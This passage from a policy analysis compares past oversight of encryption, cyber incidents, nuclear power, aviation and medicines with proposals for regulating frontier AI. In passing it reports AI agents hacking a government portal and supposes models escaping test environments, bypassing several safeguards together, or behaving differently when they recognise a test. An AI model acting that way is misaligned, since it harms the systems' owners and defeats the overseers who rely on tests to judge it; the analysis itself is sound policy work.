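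Few others wanted the Clipper chip. In *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance*, the computer scientist Matt Blaze recalls critics asking, among other objections, why criminals would use encryption that the government had announced it could read. The NSA had also designed the cipher in secret, so outsiders could not check it.

In 1994 Blaze found a flaw in the Clipper chip. With each call, the chip sent a block of data that agents needed to find its key, and the receiving chip would not work without a valid block. But the code that validated each block was only 16 bits long, so it had just 65,536 possible values. A user could try random blocks until one passed, which Blaze estimated would take about 42 minutes, and then make encrypted calls that the police could not read. The NSA had some of the world's best codebreakers and still missed this flaw, which is a good argument for letting outsiders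 examine the government's tests of AI models.

The administration then suggested that approved private bodies hold the keys, and offered to let companies export stronger encryption products if they agreed. It eventually dropped this proposal too. *A Milestone in Encryption Control* argues that industry's warnings about lost growth abroad contributed most to the policy's failure.

#### Code as speech

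Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, wrote an encryption program called Snuffle and asked the State Department whether he needed a licence to publish it. Officials replied that he needed one for the code, instructions in English and an academic paper about the method, though they later exempted the paper. He sued in 1995.

In the Ninth Circuit's *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999), two of the three judges ruled for Bernstein. They held that cryptographers use source code to express scientific ideas, much as mathematicians use equations. They objected mainly to the procedure for licensing exports. Officials could refuse a licence whenever an export seemed inconsistent with national security or foreign policy, and they had to decide within 90 days unless they referred the case to the president, who had no deadline. The rules also barred applicants from challenging a refusal in court. The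 judges expressed no view on object code, which resembles model weights more closely than source code does.

After the court withdrew the opinion and the government relaxed the rules, Bernstein challenged the new rules too. He lost in 2003 because the judge found that he no longer had standing to sue, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*. Eight years of litigation produced no final ruling on whether the government could license code. But the withdrawn opinion embarrassed the government while it was reconsidering the policy, and it shows what a careful judge might require of a licensing law for AI: clear criteria, short deadlines and prompt access to a court.

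#### Why the controls failed

The controls restricted exports of encryption software that foreigners could write themselves. The mathematics had been public since 1976, and a competent programmer with an ordinary computer could turn it into software. Snuffle's code filled fewer than four printed pages. The rules also exempted printed books, so in 1997 supporters of PGP, a popular encryption program, carried its code to Europe on paper and scanned it into a computer.

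*Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products* (Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues, 1999) found 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States, up 22 percent in about a year and a half. An industry group that opposed U.S. export controls helped pay for the survey, and only 167 of the products clearly used strong encryption. Neither fact does much to justify the controls, because a foreign buyer needed only one good product.

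Export controls also helped foreign competitors. Hoffman and colleagues quote a government advisory committee's account of Brokat, a German company that offered banks stronger encryption than they could get in American browsers. Within about four years, Brokat had 250 employees and half of Europe's internet banking market.

Officials had a reasonable argument for the encryption controls. A small group of companies supplied much of the world's software, so weak encryption in their products left a great deal of traffic readable. The controls could not have lasted, but they may have succeeded as a temporary measure by giving intelligence agencies several useful years. Outsiders can't judge whether they did, because the agencies kept the results secret.

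In January 2000 the Commerce Department gave up most of its controls on encryption exports. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to Encryption Items* (2000) let companies sell encryption of any strength to private customers abroad, usually after a technical review. A company could go ahead if officials had not objected within 30 days of a complete application. Anyone publishing free encryption source code online only had to email the bureau a copy or a link. Companies still needed a licence to sell some products to foreign governments, and the rule kept the restrictions on exports to seven countries, including Iran and North Korea.

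The bureau, now the Bureau of Industry and Security, therefore kept its authority over software while giving up most of the controls. Hoefer argues that the disputes of the 1990s established that export law can cover code, long before the June 2026 order against Anthropic.

### The Cyber Safety Review Board

President Biden ordered the creation of the Cyber Safety Review Board in May 2021, and the Department of Homeland Security set it up the following February. Its members, who came from government and private companies, investigated serious hacks and recommended changes. The board was loosely modeled on the one that investigates plane crashes. It could not fine anyone or demand documents.

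Biden ordered the board to review SolarWinds first, a Russian operation that had breached federal agencies through a software update, but the board never carried out that review. Its first report, in 2022, covered a flaw in Log4j, free software used in many other products. The second covered Lapsus$, a loose group of hackers, some of them teenagers, who had broken into large companies with simple tricks.

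The third report, in March 2024, was the most important. It examined how Chinese hackers had used a stolen Microsoft key to forge logins and read senior American officials' email. The board found that Microsoft could have prevented the intrusion, and it criticised the company's security culture. After the board questioned Microsoft's public account of how the hackers might have got the key, the company corrected it. In *What's Next for the Cyber Safety Review Board?*, Greene (2025) credits the report with prompting Microsoft's chief executive to tell staff to put security ahead of other priorities. Greene led the drafting of Biden's order and later served on the board, so he has an interest in defending the board, but his examples are specific.

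He also lists mistakes. Members from technology companies often had to step aside because of conflicts of interest, and a less cooperative company than Microsoft could have refused to talk. The board also reported through CISA, the agency that helps hacked companies recover. During Salt Typhoon, a Chinese operation against American telephone companies, victims feared that whatever they told CISA would reach the board. Similarly, an AI developer might tell the Commerce Department's model testers less about an accident if it feared that another office in the department would use the information to restrict its models.

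The Cyber Safety Review Board was investigating Salt Typhoon when the Trump administration took office. On 20 January 2025 the acting homeland security secretary dismissed the members of every advisory committee in the department, in a memo that did not name the board (TechTarget, *Former CSRB members largely silent on dismissal*). One dismissed member told Axios that the board had taken a few years to learn how to run an investigation (*Board firings, loyalty tests thin out U.S. government's cyber bench*, 2025). A former member expected any successors to start almost from scratch.

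Biden's order stayed in force, but by September 2025 the administration had appointed nobody to the board. *Bipartisan Senate leaders introduce bill to bolster telecom cybersecurity* (Starks, 2026) reports that two senators proposed voluntary security standards for telephone companies a year later. They did not have the board's account of what had gone wrong.

#### Whether a statute would protect a new board

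In September 2026 Senator Ed Markey proposed a board to investigate hacks by AI agents. Its five members, confirmed by the Senate for five-year terms, could subpoena witnesses and would also study near misses, but would not assign legal blame (Johnson, 2026, *New bill would create federal investigative body for AI-driven hacks*). DiMolfetta (2026), in *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board*, reported a separate proposal in November with support from both parties.

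Johnson gives a good example of why someone other than the developer should investigate. OpenAI's agents broke into an Australian government statistics portal in June, and the company found out in August. Australia's prime minister said OpenAI told his government only on 10 September, in an email to a general inbox. Markey's board would cover hacks that affect federal systems or critical infrastructure, so this incident and the Hugging Face break-in might not have qualified.

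A statute would fix the Cyber Safety Review Board's lack of subpoena power, but it might not keep such a board running. In early 2025, Trump dismissed the Democratic members of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, which Congress had created to check surveillance programmes. Brookings' *Why dismantling the PCLOB and CSRB threatens privacy and national security* explains that the dismissals left it without a quorum. But its staff, or its one remaining member, could still publish a report on work already under way. The Cyber Safety Review Board's unfinished investigation had no such protection. Congress could protect an AI board's investigations by letting its permanent staff complete and publish them when seats are empty.

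### Scores on the five oversight tasks

The scores below are rough judgements on a scale from 0 (no real ability to do the task) to 3 (an ability that covered everyone who mattered).

| Task | Gene splicing under NIH | Encryption export controls | Cyber Safety Review Board |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowing what is being built | 2: universities had to report, companies could choose | 1: officials saw only what companies wanted to export | 0: not its job |
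| Testing it | 2: NIH paid for experiments on the risks | 2: government experts reviewed products | 0: not its job |
| Stopping or restricting it | 2: NIH could cut off grants but could not stop a company | 1: exports slowed, home use continued | 0: no power |
| Keeping it secure | 2: strict containment, voluntary for companies | 0: the methods were already public | 1: Microsoft changed its priorities |
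| Investigating incidents | 1: NIH looked into its own grant holders | 1: prosecutors investigated PGP's author but never charged him | 2: one very good inquiry, one abandoned |

None of the scores is a 3. NIH came closest, but each of its powers weakened when the work moved from universities to companies.

### Where the comparison with frontier AI holds

NIH's success depended on federal funding. The government paid for most academic gene splicing research, so a scientist who lost federal support might have to close the laboratory. A frontier AI developer can afford to lose a federal contract because private investors and customers pay for its models.

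The voluntary cooperation of biotechnology companies is a better precedent for the September accord, in which six AI companies promised to let auditors check their safety work. Both industries had reason to fear a stricter law. But the drug makers also knew they would eventually need the FDA's approval, whereas an AI developer will not need anyone's approval to release its next model.

The small number of frontier developers is a real advantage for the government, because training is so expensive. Bernstein could write Snuffle alone. A training run of 10²⁶ operations would keep 100,000 chips busy for about a month, and if each chip cost $2 an hour the bill would be:

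100,000 × $2 × 24 hours × 30 days = $144 million

Few organisations can pay to train a frontier model, and those organisations need chips that the government can count. The failure of encryption controls is therefore weak evidence about whether officials could control this training. It is more relevant to what happens a few years later, when cheaper methods let more people build equally capable models. Encryption also had a few dominant suppliers at first, and foreign rivals took advantage of the restrictions on them.

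Encryption and AI are most alike in how they can be copied, but only after a developer publishes a model's weights. Officials cannot recall the copies after that, just as they could not recall copies of the encryption program PGP. Until then, the weights are a secret that nobody can recreate from a research paper without paying for the training, whereas encryption's methods were already in journals. Security at the developer can therefore keep the technology from spreading, which encryption controls could never do.

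Encryption and AI both protect people as well as threaten them. Weak export encryption exposed ordinary users to attackers, and the June order against Anthropic took good tools away from defenders. In both cases, officials thought first about foreign adversaries and seem to have given less weight to these harms.

All three precedents are less encouraging because AI development moves faster. NIH took almost two years to get from the 1974 letter to its guidelines, and the board took about seven months to report on Microsoft. Anthropic released three major models between June and November 2026. The biologists could wait because they had voluntarily stopped the riskiest work and had no customers to lose. NIH's later changes were also nearly all relaxations, which the people bound by the rules rarely resist much. If AI models prove more dangerous than expected, officials will have to tighten rules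 on companies already earning billions from those models.

The gene-splicing guidelines offer one useful model for internal deployment because they applied inside the laboratory, long before anyone had a product to sell. From 1978, each university's biosafety committee had to include at least two people with no other connection to the university. A developer could give outsiders a similar role in approving risky experiments with unreleased models, such as tests of how well its agents can hack. NIH could require outside members because it paid for the research, so Congress would have to authorize a similar requirement for private AI developers.

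## How dedicated regulators handled nuclear power, aviation and medicines

Congress gave the regulators of nuclear reactors, aircraft and medicines the power to keep products off the market, which the National Institutes of Health did not have over companies' gene-spliced products. Critics have since accused each of these regulators both of letting dangerous products through and of holding up useful ones.

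### The Atomic Energy Commission's two jobs

From 1946 nuclear technology was a government monopoly under the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC). In 1954 Congress opened it to private companies and told the AEC both to encourage the new industry and to protect the public from its hazards. Walker (2000), in *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946*, attributes Congress's hurry to open the industry largely to fear of falling behind other countries, above all the Soviet Union. One AEC member spoke of a "nuclear power race".

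The Atomic Energy Commission could block a reactor at two points, because a utility needed a permit to build a plant and a separate licence to run it. Nobody had much experience with commercial reactors, so officials judged each design individually, with advice from a committee of outside experts.

In 1956 a group of utilities applied to build Fermi 1, an advanced type of reactor, about 30 miles from Detroit. An expert committee said it had too little information to be sure that the reactor could run safely there. *Regulating Change and Changing Regulation* (Longstreth, Saunders et al., 2026) recounts that the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) had already agreed to attend the groundbreaking. The AEC granted the permit. Some years later, 2 of the reactor's 103 fuel assemblies melted, but no radiation escaped.

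The AEC's jobs of promoting and regulating nuclear power conflicted again in 1970 and 1971, when its researchers tested emergency cooling on a model reactor core nine inches long. About 90 percent of the emergency water ran out through the simulated leak without reaching the core. A real core was 12 feet long and arranged differently, so the tests did not prove that working plants would fail. But the AEC was under pressure to license plants faster, and it tried to keep the results from the public and even from the congressional committee that supervised it. When the news got out, the AEC had to hold hearings that lasted 135 days, and it lost much of the public's trust. An AI regulator inside the Commerce Department, which also promotes exports, could face a similar conflict.

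### A separate safety regulator

Congress abolished the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) in October 1974. It gave research and promotion to one new agency and safety to another, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which opened in January 1975. According to the NRC's *Our History*, supporters and critics of nuclear power both wanted the split. Critics thought the AEC was too close to the industry. President Nixon, facing an oil shortage, hoped that an agency that only regulated would license plants sooner. The NRC took over the AEC's licensing powers, but officials who promoted reactors could no longer override its safety judgements.

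On 28 March 1979, a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. The operators misread their instruments and turned down the emergency cooling, and about half the core melted. Similar faults had occurred at other plants, but nobody had put the reports together. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had taken over regulation from the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) in 1975, but a presidential commission found "some of the old AEC promotional philosophy" in important NRC offices. The NRC then set up an office to study data from working plants and stationed at least two inspectors at each site. It issued eight times as many fines in 1987 as in 1978.

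The government has recently pushed the NRC back towards promoting nuclear power. In 2024 Congress told it to revise its mission to avoid limiting nuclear energy unnecessarily. In May 2025 President Trump accused it of "throttling nuclear power development" in Executive Order 14300 and ordered a wholesale revision of its rules. His administration also fired one of the NRC's commissioners. Some of the changes since then look sensible. Companies can now reuse test data from military and Energy Department reactors, but must still show that their own design meets the NRC's requirements (Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026)). In November the NRC decided to limit reviews by its outside experts to new designs and important safety issues (Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026)). Longstreth and colleagues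 had recommended this, but they also warn that too much restructuring could make the public lose confidence in the NRC.

### Whether licensing made plants safer or stopped them being built

Delays in licensing reactors began before the NRC existed. The average wait for a construction permit rose from 13 months in 1966 to 37 months in 1970. During the 1960s the caseload of its predecessor, the AEC, grew sixfold while staff grew by half, so each employee had about four times as much work. Understaffing can therefore make a regulator slow even when its rules are reasonable.

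The Breakthrough Institute's *It's the Regulation, Stupid* blames regulation for most of the rise in nuclear construction costs. Reactors under construction during the Three Mile Island accident had a median cost 2.8 times that of earlier reactors and took 2.2 times as long to build. After the accident, the NRC imposed hundreds of new requirements, some of which made companies rebuild finished work. The institute argues that these requirements improved safety very little, because studies found no detectable health effects from the accident itself.

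*Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction* (Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues, 2020) examines the containment building, the airtight shell that holds in radiation after an accident. The cost of constructing it more than doubled between 1976 and 2017. The paper attributes about 30 percent of the increase to safety staff and inspections interrupting the work. The rest came mainly from design changes and falling productivity on site, where workers often waited for tools or for other crews to finish. The 30 percent may understate the effect of regulation, since some of the design changes were also for safety. Even so, the finding is hard to reconcile with the claim that regulation caused nearly all of the cost overruns.

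Factors other than licensing also stopped companies from building reactors. American utilities placed their last reactor orders of that period in 1978, the year before the Three Mile Island accident. The American Action Forum criticises the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's later licensing process because only two reactors entered service in nearly 40 years. But utilities had applied to build 28 reactors by 2010, and Longstreth and colleagues put much of the blame for the collapse of these plans on cheap natural gas, weak demand for electricity and a shortage of skilled workers.

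The safety benefit is just as hard to measure. The containment building at Three Mile Island kept in nearly all the radiation, which supports the AEC's earlier insistence on one. No member of the American public is known to have died of radiation from an accident at a commercial reactor, but serious accidents are so rare that this record is weak evidence for any particular rule. The harm from building fewer reactors may have been much larger than that benefit. Pushker Kharecha and James Hansen estimated in 2013 that nuclear power had prevented about 1.8 million deaths worldwide by replacing fuels that pollute the air. The NRC did not have to count the deaths caused when utilities burned coal instead.

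### From the first pilot licences to the FAA

According to the U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission's *The Federal Aviation Administration and Its Predecessor Agencies*, aviation industry leaders urged Congress to pass the Air Commerce Act of 1926 because they thought flying would not become a large business until it was safer. The Act let the Commerce Department license aircraft, certify pilots and fine offenders.

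The department also ran the radio beacons that pilots used to navigate, so it sometimes had to investigate its own mistakes. In 1935 an airliner crash in Missouri killed Senator Bronson Cutting. The department blamed the airline, while a Senate committee blamed the department's navigation equipment. In 1938 Congress created a new aviation authority with a separate board to investigate accidents. President Roosevelt abolished the board two years later and gave its work to another agency. Today's investigator, the National Transportation Safety Board, dates from 1967 and became fully independent in the mid-1970s. It can demand evidence and recommend changes, but it cannot write rules or punish anyone, so its investigations never have to judge rules it wrote.

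On 30 June 1956 two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon, killing all 128 people aboard. Air traffic had more than doubled since the Second World War, according to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), but the government had done little to prevent collisions. Two more, both between civil and military aircraft, followed in the spring of 1958. A senator introduced a bill that May, and the president signed it on 23 August. It created the FAA, then called the Federal Aviation Agency, and gave it authority its predecessor had lacked over airspace that civil and military aircraft shared.

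Flying became safer only gradually under the new agency. In December 1960 two airliners collided over New York, killing 134 people. But the long-term record is very good. Between February 2009 and January 2025, no American passenger airline had a crash that killed more than one person. Better engines, radar and training contributed, as did the habit of investigating each accident and changing the rules afterward.

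### Boeing checks its own aircraft

The FAA has never had enough engineers to check every part of a new airliner, so it appoints some of the manufacturer's employees to check parts of the design on its behalf. Until 2005 it chose these people itself. It then began letting large companies choose them and manage them as a group.

Boeing used this system for the 737 MAX, which the FAA approved in 2017. The plane had new software, called MCAS, that could push its nose down if a sensor showed the nose rising too steeply. During development Boeing made the software about four times as powerful, but the FAA staff who judged what pilots needed to know did not learn of important changes. Boeing later admitted that two of its pilots had misled those staff. The pilots' manuals did not mention the software, which relied on one sensor at a time.

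On 29 October 2018, a faulty sensor triggered flight-control software on a Lion Air 737 MAX flying from Jakarta, and 189 people died. The FAA then estimated that, without a fix, the fleet might have as many as 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. It warned pilots but let the plane keep flying. On 10 March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed for much the same reason, bringing the death toll to 346. The FAA grounded the plane three days later, after most other countries had done so.

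Delegation can work when the regulator knows enough to question what it is told. At Boeing, the people doing the checks worked for managers who had a schedule to meet. In a 2016 company survey, 39 percent of respondents said they had perceived undue pressure. A 2020 law required the FAA to approve each of the people doing these checks individually and barred it from delegating certain new, critical features before reviewing them itself. The private verifiers in the FRONTIER Act would at least work for separate companies, though developers would still pay them.

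Stricter checking also causes delays. Some later versions of the MAX were still waiting for approval in 2025, years after Boeing had planned to deliver them.

### Medicines before and after 1938

Under the Food and Drugs Act of 1906, officials could seize contaminated or mislabelled medicines, but companies did not have to test a drug for safety before selling it. In 1937 a chemist at a Tennessee company made a liquid form of sulfanilamide, which doctors used against infections. He dissolved the drug in diethylene glycol, a poison normally used as antifreeze. Ballentine (1981), in *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death*, reports that the company checked the mixture's flavour, appearance and smell but not whether it was toxic. The mixture killed 105 people, according to *Elixirs, diluents*, a history of the episode.

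The FDA sent almost all of its 239 inspectors and chemists to find the remaining bottles. They and local officials recovered more than 234 of the 240 gallons. But the company had broken the law only by calling the drug an "elixir" rather than a "solution", and this was the FDA's only legal ground for seizing it. The word "elixir" falsely implied that the drug contained alcohol.

Congress had been debating a stronger drug law for several years. The FDA wanted powers that included inspecting factories and banning false claims about treatments. After the deaths, Congress added a requirement that companies show a new drug is safe before selling it, and passed the law in June 1938. A company could begin selling the drug after 60 days unless the FDA objected or extended the review.

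The FDA kept thalidomide off the American market. Doctors in Europe gave the drug to pregnant women for nausea and insomnia, and more than 10,000 babies worldwide were born with severe defects. In 1960 Frances Kelsey, an FDA reviewer, told the American manufacturer that its evidence of safety was incomplete, and she kept asking for more until the danger became clear the following year. The manufacturer had given samples to more than a thousand doctors for trials, and the FDA found 17 affected American births.

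The public reaction to the thalidomide disaster helped pass a bill that a senator had begun mainly because of high drug prices. From 1962 a company had to prove that its drug worked and get the FDA's explicit approval, whereas before it could sell the drug if the FDA didn't object within 60 days. The disaster was an odd argument for requiring proof of effectiveness, since thalidomide did help people sleep and the FDA had already blocked it under the existing safety rule. But the requirement removed many useless medicines. By 1984 the FDA had reviewed 3,443 products approved before 1962 and found 1,051 of them ineffective.

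### The cost of slow reviews, and of fast ones

In 1973 the economist Sam Peltzman calculated that the number of new drugs reaching Americans each year had fallen from more than 40 before the 1962 law to about 16 after it. He concluded that patients lost more from missing good drugs than they gained from avoiding bad ones. Critics replied that the fall had begun before 1962 and that many of the lost drugs would have been of little use. Still, doctors in Britain could often prescribe a new drug years before American doctors could.

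In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge companies a fee for each application and use the money to hire reviewers. In return the agency promised to meet deadlines. The median approval time for ordinary drugs fell from 27 months in 1993 to about 14 months in 2001.

The economist Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated in 2008 that faster reviews had saved at least 140,000 years of patients' lives. They put the harm from drugs that companies later withdrew at no more than about 56,000 years. In the same year, Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist who studies the FDA, and two colleagues published evidence that drugs approved just before a deadline were more likely to have serious safety problems later, though the agency disputed their data. Faster review was probably worthwhile overall because it came with money for more reviewers, but a deadline can push officials to approve something they would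 rather study longer. The 30-day reviews proposed for AI models could have the same effect.

### Disasters and the dates of the laws

The history of nuclear power, aviation and medicines only partly supports the common claim that Congress waits for a disaster before creating a strong regulator.

| Technology | First use | First federal power to block | Years between | Later change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
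| Nuclear power | First reactor, 1942 | AEC permits, 1954 | 12 | Separate safety regulator, 1975 |
| Aviation | First powered flight, 1903 | Aircraft and pilot licences, 1926 | 23 | FAA, 1958 |
| Medicines | Aspirin, an early mass-market synthetic drug, 1899 | FDA safety review, 1938 | 39 | Proof of effectiveness, 1962 |

The length of the delay before regulation depends heavily on the starting point. The first full-scale American nuclear power plant opened in 1957, so the government gained the power to block plants three years before commercial use. Counting from the first scheduled airline in 1914, regulation of aviation took 12 years instead of 23. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, so four years without a regulator for general-purpose AI is not unusually long, though AI has spread faster than any of these technologies.

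Disasters clearly helped pass three of the six laws behind the table: the drug laws of 1938 and 1962 and the aviation law of 1958. The other three had different causes. The aviation industry wanted public confidence in 1926, the government wanted to open nuclear power to business safely in 1954, and by 1974 both sides had lost patience with the AEC. The claim that disaster must come first is therefore too strong. It is more accurate for rules that an established industry resists, and frontier AI may be closer to that case than to aviation in 1926. All six laws passed, so they do not show how often a disaster leads to no new law.

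Disasters also seem mainly to speed up existing bills. Both drug laws began as stalled bills, and the 1938 law came about eight months after the sulfanilamide deaths. A disaster can also change a bill's contents, as Congress added the safety review to the 1938 law only after the deaths. Lawmakers who want a measured AI law have reason to settle the details early, because they may have little time to do so after a catastrophe.

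### What these regulators could measure

Drug reviewers can compare patients who took a drug with similar patients who did not. They can also estimate how large an unseen danger might be. If none of 3,000 patients in a trial suffers a particular side effect, statisticians can be about 95 percent confident that its true rate is no higher than:

3 ÷ 3,000 = 1 in 1,000

An AI tester who gets no dangerous answers to 3,000 questions can do the same calculation, but the result applies only if users ask similar questions. People who want to misuse a model will look for different ones. The tester's one advantage is that repeating a test is cheap and injures nobody.

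Nuclear engineers can estimate the chance of accidents that have never happened. In 1972 the AEC recruited Norman Rasmussen, a professor of nuclear engineering, to do this for a major reactor accident, as Wellock (2021), in *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, describes. His team broke each accident down into smaller failures and combined their probabilities. For example, suppose a large pipe breaks once in 10,000 years of operation and the emergency cooling fails once in every 1,000 times it is needed. The chance of both in a given year is:

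1/10,000 × 1/1,000 = 1 in 10 million

The Reactor Safety Study, published by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) in 1975, estimated the chance of a reactor accident from the probabilities of individual equipment failures. Multiplying the probabilities of two failures gives the chance of both only if they have no common cause. In March 1975, a technician looking for air leaks with a candle at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama set fire to electrical cables and nearly disabled one reactor's safety equipment. The NRC withdrew its full endorsement of the study's summary in January 1979, two months before the Three Mile Island accident. Engineers have since improved the method, and the NRC still uses it.

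The method is harder to apply to AI because testers have no reliable failure rates for the parts of a model. A capable model may also try to bypass several safeguards at once, so multiplying their separate failure rates could make the system look far safer than it is. Unlike a valve, a model may recognise a test and behave differently during it.

Aircraft manufacturers must show that a failure capable of destroying the plane is expected less than once in a billion flight hours. They estimate this by testing parts and combining the results, and the FAA can then check the estimate against millions of real flights. The estimate also depends on assumptions. For the 737 MAX, Boeing had assumed that pilots would recognise the flight-control software's error and correct it within seconds. AI has no agreed equivalent of the flight hour and no agreed limit on acceptable failures.

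### Scholars who reject the comparisons

Carpenter and Carson Ezell argued in *An FDA for AI?* (2024) that a simple copy of drug approval would suit frontier AI badly. A drug is a definite product, whereas a developer can keep changing a model and other companies can build it into their own systems. Regulators also know roughly what kinds of harm a drug might cause, but they may not be able to list the ways a new model could be dangerous. Carpenter has spent much of his career studying how the FDA gained its authority, and much of his work is sympathetic to the agency.

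The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor object more broadly in *AI safety is not a model property* (2024) that safety depends on how people use a model, so an inspector cannot assess it by examining the model alone. An email asking someone to open an attachment may be a fraud or ordinary office work, and the model that writes it often lacks the context to distinguish the two. They would put more effort into defences outside the model, such as email filters.

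This argument is persuasive for fraud, but less so for a model that breaks out of its developer's test environment, since no outside user is involved. Drugs also have uses the FDA did not approve, because doctors may legally prescribe them for other conditions. The FDA still requires evidence about a drug's main use and acts when later reports show a danger.

Regulators can start work before they have good measurements of the harms. The AEC began licensing reactors when its own advisers admitted that deciding whether a hazard was low enough was "a matter of competent judgment", though Fermi 1 shows how easily a government in a hurry can overrule that judgement. *Certified Safe* (2024), which argues for approving frontier models before release, accepts that some groundwork has to come first. The FDA also built up its methods gradually, and it had been regulating medicines for more than 30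 years before it gained the power to keep an unsafe one off the market.
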